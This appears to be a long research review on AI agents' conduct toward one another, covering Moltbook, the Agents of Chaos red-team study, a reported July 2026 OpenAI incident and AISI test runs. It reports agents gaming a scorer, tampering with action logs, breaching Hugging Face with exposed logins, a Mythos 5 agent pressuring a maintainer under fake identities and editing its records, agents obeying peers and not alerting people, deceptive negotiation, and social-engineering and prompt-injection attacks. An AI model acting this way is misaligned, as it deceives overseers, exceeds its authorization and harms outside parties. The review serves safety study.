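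An agent can post irregularly without human help because it doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, its score will tend toward √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats would score about 0.71, and only one that posts at more than three quarters of them would score below 0.5. Many authors in the unclear group may therefore have been autonomous. Over many posts, skipping heartbeats at random can't raise the score above 1, so a much higher score needs another explanation.

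One possible explanation is that Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for about 44 hours by Li's account. An agent that posted exactly every four hours would score 0, but if one of its eleven intervals were the outage, it would score about 1.5. Li doesn't describe any correction for the outage.

The outage also weakens Li's main evidence that the method works. Owners had to log their agents in again after the restart, and 87.7 percent of the authors who posted in the first six hours had scores above 1, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that agents with people behind them came back first. But an agent that returned early and had also posted before the outage would have a long gap in its record, which alone could produce a high score. Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. The stated start and end are almost 68 hours apart, and Li counts 101 comments from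 one group of accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly down.

Automated accounts can also post in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and classified 99 as irregular, although their typical gap between actions was under four minutes. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Irregular timing therefore doesn't prove that a person was writing, though these figures include comments and Li's scores use only posts.

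*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that the agents' activity followed a daily rhythm matching their owners' time zones. The owners may have been prompting their agents during the day, or turning their computers off at night.

### Were the hostile posts evidence about models?

Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from authors who scored above 1. For two other themes, the first author had posted too little to be scored. The first anti-human post came from an author who scored 0.88, in the unclear range. An autonomous agent that posted at about a fifth of its heartbeats would score about the same, so the timing method doesn't show that people started the anti-human posts.

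Knowing who posted first also doesn't reveal who wrote the rest. Li searched by keyword and counted any post containing "humans are" as anti-human, so the first match may not even have been hostile. Anti-human posts were rare throughout, but their decline from 0.43 percent of all posts before the outage to 0.14 percent afterward is a better clue to who wrote them. The decline would make sense if people had been prompting these posts and didn't bother to reconnect, but the novelty may also have worn off.

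Even a hostile post from a clearly autonomous agent would be hard to interpret, because the agent's owner could have written a hostile character into its personality file. Moltbook also suggested topics, and Li traces the common phrase "my human" to the site's instructions. To find out whether other agents had made an agent hostile, researchers would need its full context. They could then rerun the agent with neutral posts in place of the other agents' posts.

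The agents may not have influenced one another much anyway. Li cites a count by Lin and colleagues in which over 93 percent of comments received no reply. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites David Holtz's finding that conversations were shallow and agents seldom answered each other. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4 percent of post authors never commented in their own threads. However, Moltbook's regular instructions did not include checking for replies until about March 1, and a post can influence an agent that doesn't answer it.

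Li estimates that the influence of a human prompt halves with every 0.65 levels of replies. But this estimate relies on word counts, which fell about as quickly in threads that autonomous agents had started, so it may show only that replies are shorter than posts.

### Harmful posts and warnings

Later studies measured harmful content on a larger scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified about 2.5 million posts and comments from the site's first 40 days, and labeled 27.6 percent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts produced a fifth of this material. Human experts labeled 44,376 posts, and software extended their labels to similar texts, so some of the posts and comments counted as harmful may be misclassified. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that a classifier flagged as potentially malicious.

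Brach and colleagues found much less open hostility. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 of roughly 230,000 posts from the first 12 days. The two results are compatible because scams can be written in a friendly tone. In the larger study, nearly half of the economic content was labeled malicious, a category that includes scams, while insults and harassment made up only 3.1 percent of all content.

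Some evidence suggests that toxic posts attracted toxic comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. Chance would put only about 3 percent there if toxic posts were about as rare as toxic content overall. The researchers stress that 29.8 percent is low and conclude that commenters mostly brought the toxicity themselves. Agents may have copied the tone of what they read, or certain topics may have drawn insults in both posts and comments. For example, 35.6 percent of political content was toxic.

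Agents may also have made one another more careful. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. These posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. However, a single word such as "run" or "should" was enough to put a post in this group, and a reply could count as a warning if it contained a word like "risky." A discussion of computer security could meet both conditions without any agent correcting another.

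Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents rarely downvoted anything, so votes are a poor measure of disapproval, but voting did not restrain these accounts.

Moltbook's text could affect future models if developers train on it, which is closer to the situation in the closed-society theorem. Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Moltbook posts, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 36.6 to 18.7 percent. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4 percent, so most of the drop did not depend on agents having written the text.

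### Six agents with real tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) could be much surer of who had written what, because they ran the agents themselves and published the conversations. They set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

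Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. They described 16 cases in detail, including five failed attacks. The setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The researchers set out to show that certain failures were possible, so the number of breaches can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

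A human set up the clearest case of one agent trying to harm another. A researcher named Negev, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved in its memory a link to the document, which Negev could still edit. Negev then added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day," on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent manipulative emails to the agent Flux, trying to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, although nobody had told it to.

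The February version of the paper describes Ash as readily complying. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused about half the time, and that Negev then reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash was therefore cautious at first, but a persistent attacker could still get it to comply. Shapira and colleagues argue that sharing the link extended the attacker's control to a second agent, Jarvis, but they describe no harmful action by it.

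In another case, an agent urged caution. A researcher named Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that Natalie had approached both of them the same way and warned Mira that this was "social engineering" (manipulation to gain access). Mira agreed and promised to refuse such requests from Natalie in future.

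According to the later version, the researchers found no record of that promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a new conversation. The researchers could have checked by having Natalie repeat the request the next day. A single event like this also proves little, since two agents on the same model had responded differently to the same request before either had influenced the other.

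Agreement between agents can also make them too confident. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts in question. Each then treated the other's agreement as extra evidence, although both were relying on that same account.

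The agents sometimes refused to pass on what people gave them. One researcher asked an agent to broadcast a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the text, recognized the attack and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

### When people did the persuading

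Many of the most serious failures did not involve a second agent. In one, a researcher, Aditya, who was not the owner of the agent Ash, blamed Ash for a privacy violation and said time was running out. Aditya then asked for a list of recent emails in a specific format. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, mostly unrelated to Aditya, and later provided the full text of nine unrelated emails.

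Small changes in how or where a person asked could also overcome an agent's refusal. Jarvis declined to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but revealed it when asked for the whole email containing it. Ash noticed when someone in a familiar channel changed their display name to match its owner's. When the same person used that name in a new private channel, Ash accepted them as its owner and deleted its memory and instruction files at their request.

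These cases are evidence against the idea that agents are reliably cautious with people and lose that caution only with other models. They don't show whether people or agents are more persuasive, because twenty people were deliberately trying to cause failures, while the agents mostly waited for instructions. A fairer test would have another agent send Ash Aditya's request for the email list, with the same complaint and deadline. Researchers would need to repeat both the human and agent versions many times, starting each run from the same saved memory, because Ash sometimes refused a request and later complied.

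## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without any person urging them on. They planned the attack on a message board they had set up themselves, where only agents posted. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, by contrast, people set out to make agents misbehave.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

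### From a request for help to an attack

From the evening of July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in separate environments, with no internet access and no approved way to contact one another. But they shared a service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave messages on it.

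The agent that opened the main board had spent hours on its task and concluded it was impossible. On July 8 it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents were looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. They instead spent days trying to fool the scorer, and some tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The board's founder passed the false belief about the scorer on to a successor, which organized hundreds of agents to work on the problem.

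This search led agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server.

At that point, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against Hugging Face. Within hours, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board since at least four hours before the attack had joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all, and they reached private code and production systems. Activity dropped on July 12 when many agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, so the drop does not show that the agents changed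 their minds.

### Why agents joined

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same limit, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test.

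They also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
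| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Taken at face value, the agents' reasoning suggests that most joined to pass their own test, and only a minority joined because another agent had asked or needed help. But an agent's reasoning can leave out its peers' influence. The finance agent in Check Point's experiment, for instance, never mentioned the teammates whose example had swayed it. The labels for the agents' reasons are also rough, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail.

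### Coordinators and volunteers

OpenAI had not put any of these agents in charge of the others. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent found that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began assigning work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents often split these up and passed them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. It became an orchestrator because it had more time and good notes, and because its peers accepted its assignments.

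The agents also began using words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, and some treated these as binding. One obeyed a hold even though it could see many others ignoring it. Another, which had gained access to logins for a cloud service, noted that nobody had posted a hold on using them and concluded that it was free to find out what it could reach with them, though no agent on the board had the right to permit this.

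Some agents even risked their own chance of passing. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag and that the result could help hundreds of others. The volunteer eventually agreed in its reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

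In Check Point's test, arguments for breaking a rule made the agent more careful. Here an argument seems to have worked, but the volunteer was already cheating and had already made a promise, so the other agent only had to persuade it to give up a small chance of success.

### One refusal, one veto and no warnings

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take any part after realizing that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. A second agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using logins it had no right to use.

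Agents on the board could restrain one another, as one exchange shows. An agent had found email credentials on a hacked system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face logins and made the first breach. It was willing to break into a company's servers but was cautious about manipulating a person.

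No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were a reasonable authority. OpenAI staff had noticed an earlier version of the board on June 27, when those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

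The true number of refusals could be higher. Up to 53 of the 533 agents did not join the attack. Some of them may have refused, and others may have been busy with something else. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts it shared with Wijk and colleagues by searching for traces of the board, so an agent that realized it could contact others through the software service but chose not to look would probably not appear in the data.

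### Did the board weaken caution or attract cheaters?

The agents on the board were far from a random sample. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

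(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. The board seems to have attracted agents that were stuck, had plenty of time and were already looking for a way around their task.

Earlier events show that agents could start breaking rules without encouragement from peers. On May 8, four days before the first known message on any board, an agent in training that was not allowed to access the internet tried to get around the block because it needed files from there. On May 13, another agent couldn't find a file through public searches, so it used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for it.

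The board also came back after OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI wiped the software service on July 6, erasing the board's messages, but agents launched on July 7 had created a new board by the following afternoon. The first agents to post had no messages from peers that could have led them to misbehave. However, OpenAI had trained the main model involved while an earlier board existed, so the model may have learned the habit then.

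Selection can't explain the jump from 20 to over 90 percent, because the 533 agents were on the board before the attack began and most of them changed what they were doing within hours. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of three causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long periods. It says these messages led models to "deviate from their goal."

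But the messages may have given agents an opportunity without making them less cautious. The first breach provided a working method, so an agent that had already been willing to attack Hugging Face could now do it. Agents also learned from the messages that others were attacking, which is closer to Check Point's test, where eight teammates opened the forbidden folder. Researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the peers' example by giving isolated agents the method in a document, with no sign that any other agent had used it. If about 90 percent of them used it, the peers' example would have mattered little.

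On this evidence, selection best explains which agents came to the board, and a mix of influence and opportunity explains why they attacked together. The incident is a strong warning about what agents that are already cheating can do as a group, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent doing ordinary work would lose its caution by reading such a board.

There is no comparison with similar agents that had no board. The thousands of agents that never found it are a poor substitute, because many of them had tasks they could solve. A fair test would randomly assign agents to solvable or impossible tasks, then give half of each group access to a board where other agents were planning an attack. If agents with solvable tasks joined too, the evidence that the board influenced them would be much stronger. OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, but researchers could run this test with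 GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that also took part.

### An unusual model with fewer safeguards

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 122 of the 1,196 agents in the main set of transcripts from the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which implies that around 60 percent of the internal model's agents on the board joined, compared with 30 percent of Sol's. This suggests that whether an agent joined depended on its model as well as on the board. But the figures are rounded, and Sol's agents may have had smaller budgets or stopped before the attack began.

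OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents' system prompts were simpler than the ones in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, using the products' prompt and software reduced a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task more than 100-fold in some cases. The agents' instructions and setup may therefore explain much of their lack of caution. But these tests did not compare agents with and without peers, so they can't show whether a message board would gradually make an agent with better instructions less cautious.

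The incident combined all four differences from an ordinary chat: the messages came from peers, the agents had tools, the group was large, and the work lasted for days. No person posted on the board, so the incident provides no comparison between how agents treat people and how they treat each other.

OpenAI argues that the board put the models in a situation unlike their training, in which they talk to other agents through an official tool. That would be a distribution shift. But OpenAI also found that some models, including the main one in the attack, had occasionally used improvised channels during training and been rewarded for it. It attributes this habit to training with subagents. For these models, the board may have triggered a learned habit as well as exposed a gap in their training.

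The evidence about the agents' reasoning has another weakness. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They found that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summaries could therefore make the agents look more reasonable than they were. The message count is more reliable because it came from the board's own records.

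OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public details. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark a removal. The investigation did not cover what in training caused the behavior.

### Agents in separate test runs at AISI

Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

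In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of an open-source program, created fake identities and pressured one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Some agents also left accounts and materials online that agents in later runs could reuse. Wijk and colleagues cite the incident as another example of improvised message boards. The contact Scientific American describes is looser than at OpenAI, where agents answered one another and divided up work, but it still means the test runs were not fully isolated. Similarly, on July 19, OpenAI agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain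 administrator access. Starting each agent with an empty memory does not isolate it from earlier agents if it can read what they saved elsewhere.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. But some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so an impossible task was not the only possible cause. The fake identities are further evidence that an agent can commit serious violations without many other agents doing the same. The rate of 10 runs in 122 can't, however, be used as the missing comparison for OpenAI's 90 percent, because the tasks, most of the models and the agents' internet access were different.

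## Training models for exchanges with other models

Developers could try to make models more cautious with one another by training them on exchanges between agents. Some already train models to work in teams, mainly to help the models get more done. OpenAI and Anthropic have each linked unwanted behavior to training for dealing with other agents.

### Models already write much of the training data

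Models write some of the data used in safety training, so people write less of it than the phrase "human dialogue" suggests. WildJailbreak, a public dataset from 2024, contains about 262,000 prompts with replies. To make it, models combined jailbreak tactics from real chat logs into new harmful requests and wrote harmless requests that look similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's training data as a proprietary mix that includes text from other models, but gives no proportions.

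Models can play every part in training data for agents. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote the software for simulated workplaces, another played the user, and a third hid malicious instructions where the agent would read them. *ToolHazard* also compares its training data with two earlier datasets for agent safety. In all three, models wrote the attacks, which came from the user or from the environment, including emails, documents and tool results. None of the datasets had a separate category for attacks from another agent.

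Models see plenty of text by other models in training, but it is usually labeled as coming from a user or a tool. An unfamiliar writing style is therefore an unlikely cause of failures between agents. Unfamiliar roles are a more likely cause, because a model that has learned to refuse a simulated user may never have practiced refusing an orchestrator or a peer.

### Whose instructions count

The rules about authority between agents grew out of defenses against prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They trained models on two kinds of examples. In the first, they split a request into compatible parts at different levels, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher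 one, and the model learned to answer as if the lower one were absent. For example, if a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the assistant should reply as it would have without that line.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks roles by authority, so a request from another model that arrives as a tool result has no authority of its own.

Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, includes guidance on dealing with other agents. Claude's "principals" are the parties whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. A person or an AI can be an operator or a user, depending on its role in the conversation. An orchestrator therefore acts as an operator or user for the subagents it starts, but it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. Claude does not have to obey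 agents that aren't its principals. It should be courteous to them by default, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile. In general, Claude should apply the same values and judgment to AI systems as to people in the same roles, while remaining alert to relevant differences.

Under these rules, a model should refuse a harmful request from an orchestrator just as it would refuse one from a human user. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.8 follows the constitution in about 1,000 conversations, scoring 15 qualities that included honesty and the handling of conflicts between principals, but none of the 15 specifically concerned other agents.

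The same system card describes a case where that may have mattered. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute inspected Opus 4.8's results on Petri, a set of automated tests with simulated users and tools. They found only one clear case of seriously concerning behavior that compromised AI safety measures, and in that case Opus 4.8 was following instructions from another AI system. One case from a light inspection can't establish a pattern, but it justifies further testing.

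A ranking of senders also can't settle every case. An orchestrator with real authority can still relay a harmful task, so the agent needs to judge the task as well as the sender. The agent should ignore an injected command completely, but it shouldn't ignore everything a peer writes. If a peer warns that a folder contains the only copy of a file, the agent should stop and check, even though the peer has no authority over it.

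### Two agents that learn to correct each other

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of agents with a method called WaltzRL. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent reasons in private about the answer and labels it unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the label is unsafe or over-refusing, the feedback agent sends advice and the conversation agent revises the answer.

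Both agents learn by reinforcement learning at the same time. An AI judge checks each answer, and the conversation agent gets a reward R_c of 1 if the answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward has three parts:

R_f = αDL + λL + γF

D is the improvement in the answer, R_c(new answer) − R_c(old answer). L is 1 if the feedback agent's labels match the judge's, and F is 1 if its output has the required format. Each is otherwise 0. The weights α, λ and γ determine how much each part counts. If the feedback agent labels an answer satisfactory, the exchange ends and D is 0. The table shows some possible rewards when all three weights are 1 and the format is correct.

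| Old answer | Label | New answer | D | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Good | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Over-refusing | Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | Satisfactory | None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Good | Unsafe | Over-refusing | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The feedback agent earns nothing extra for helpful advice if its label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found this condition crucial, because without it the improvement reward dominated training and the labels became less accurate. As the last row shows, the condition also cancels the −1 penalty for spoiling a good answer, because the agent can spoil one only after mislabeling it, and a wrong label sets L to 0. The only thing that discourages the agent from spoiling good answers is therefore the reward it loses for the wrong label.

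The training reduced the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0 to 4.6 percent. It also reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, from 45.3 to 9.9 percent. By contrast, filters that replace risky answers with refusals made over-refusal worse.

Letting the agents exchange feedback without any training already reduced both problems, but the feedback agent stepped in too often. Replacing the advice with a fixed sentence based on the correct labels gave worse results than WaltzRL, so the content of the advice mattered too. Detailed advice was especially important for getting the conversation agent to answer harmless requests it had refused.

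That last finding has a possible downside. The conversation agent is learning to give up a refusal because another model advises it to, which is useful only if the adviser is reliable. In Irregular's office simulation, the Reviewer gave up a correct refusal after a colleague argued with it. Researchers could check whether training makes this more likely by pairing the conversation agent, before and after training, with an adviser that tries to reverse its correct refusals. If the trained version gave in more often, the training would have made the pair safer but the agent easier for others to manipulate.

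### Training a team with an unsafe member

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, trained teams of four agents built on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one team, a solver passed its work to a verifier, then a corrector and finally a decider. In the other, three analyzers reported to a synthesizer. Before any team training, they compared both teams with a single copy of the model on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 59.1 percent for the single model, 81.7 percent for the chain and 86.7 percent for the team with a synthesizer.

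All three cases used the same model, so this is further evidence that a group can be less safe than its members. But the agents in the teams also had role prompts. A verifier's job is to check an answer, which may distract it from considering whether anyone should give the answer at all. Sending the harmful requests to a single agent with the verifier's prompt would show how much of the increase came from the role. The single model was also far from safe on its own.

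The researchers then replaced one agent with a version of the model that had lost its safety training. This made the teams even less safe, especially when the replaced agent was the solver or the synthesizer. The synthesizer writes the final answer, so its effect is unsurprising. The solver's effect is more worrying, because three agents with intact safety training handled its work afterward and often failed to stop it.

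Training each agent separately would miss part of this problem, because what an agent writes depends on what it has read. In a chain, the first agent answers the request q with a message m₁ = g₁(q; θ₁), where θ₁ stands for its parameters. The second agent's message is m₂ = g₂(q, m₁; θ₂), so its success depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂. Chen and colleagues therefore trained all the agents toward a shared set of added parameters, using an established technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). In its standard form, each agent i has its own copy θᵢ, the team has a shared version z, and every round has three steps:

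θᵢ ← the θ that minimizes fᵢ(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + uᵢ‖²

z ← the average of θᵢ + uᵢ over all agents

uᵢ ← uᵢ + θᵢ − z

Here fᵢ measures how badly agent i does its job, and ρ sets how strongly the copies are pulled together. The correction uᵢ adds up the agent's past differences from the shared version, so the pull back grows if the agent keeps drifting in one direction. The agents exchange parameters but not the conversations they trained on, which would suit organizations that can't pool their data.

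In teams with an unsafe member, the training reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, by up to 26.4 percent. Ordinary joint training in one place gave similar results, so the main benefit came from training the agents together. The agents also maintained their accuracy on reasoning tests, but those tests are a weak measure of over-refusal because they contain few requests that sound harmful.

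This experiment is closer than WaltzRL to the problem of a bad peer, since the other agents had to resist what one member wrote. But the harmful request still came from outside the team, so the results don't show whether the agents would refuse one that originated with a peer.

### An attacker that learns along with the agent

An agent trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, both built on Qwen3-8B. The attacker invents a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. The defender attempts the task several times, and a larger model judges each attempt.

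The defender gets +1 for staying safe and −1 for doing something unsafe, plus another +1 or −1 depending on whether it did the legitimate part of the task. When the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns the full 2 points. The attacker's score is the defender's average with the sign reversed. If the defender scores 2, 2, 0 and −2 in four attempts, its average is 0.5 and the attacker gets −0.5. Training gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary, because the defender can't learn from comparing attempts that all fail equally.

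This scoring discourages over-refusal, but it gives 0 both to an agent that refuses a harmless task and to one that finishes the task while leaking private data. A developer who considered the leak worse would have to give safety more weight.

The researchers took about 20,000 tasks from an existing collection and had a Gemini model turn roughly half of them into attacks. The attacker learned from this data before the joint training, which used 6,000 adversarial and 6,000 harmless starting points. Without this training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 49.1 percent of the time on one agent safety test and 22.2 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. Marking tool results as untrusted lowered these rates only to 48.5 and 19.3 percent. Joint training made the defender more robust and better at general tasks, and the attacker's improvements carried over to much larger target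 models.

The attacks included injected instructions, misleading tool descriptions, misinformation and user jailbreaks, but there was no category for messages from a peer. The training could still help against a peer that sends a direct command, because such a command closely resembles an injected instruction. It is less likely to help against peers like those in Check Point's test, which broke a rule without sending the agent any request.

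### Teamwork and deference

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would start training models to coordinate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. They already had an incentive, since a research system with several agents had outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on one of Anthropic's internal tests, although it used several times as much text. OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains its leading models to work with subagents.

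Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training was important in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorized communication to multi-agent training, but lists agents' adoption of one another's goals as a separate problem, without attributing it to that training. Anderson also draws on a talk by OpenAI researchers, which may be the source of the broader claim.

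Subagent training could teach a model to look for other agents without teaching it to obey them. Obedience might instead come from the ordinary instruction-following training that nearly every assistant receives. OpenAI found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. To find out whether subagent training caused the increase, researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them with subagent tasks, and compare how often each contacts other agents and how often it obeys them.

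Deference to other agents, whatever its origin, contributed to the July 2026 attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers." OpenAI describes one agent that had stopped over doubts about running unauthorized code, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The company now plans to train models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to keep to their original task despite persuasive peers. It is also expanding the rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible.

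### Competition and dishonesty

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behavior, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic discusses the change in connection with Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and negotiates with suppliers by email. Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misconduct, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

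Anderson's statement that the lying and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena "disappeared" with Opus 4.8 is too strong. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that the model still fixed prices, although less often than earlier Claude models. It showed none of the other kinds of misconduct seen in those models.

The improvement also didn't last. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer Claude model, Fable 5, had returned to deceptive tactics. It lied to a supplier about having a lower offer, and was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic may have brought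 back similar training, or more capable models may discover on their own that dishonesty is profitable.

Removing the training seems to have reduced earnings, but the simulation may exaggerate the loss. Both models started with $500. At the "high" effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, Opus 4.7 finished with $7,971 and Opus 4.8 with $5,787. At the "max" setting, they finished with $10,937 and $2,992, respectively. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8's reasoning was about five times as long at this setting, so the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Some of the shortfall may therefore be due to lost information rather than poor negotiation.

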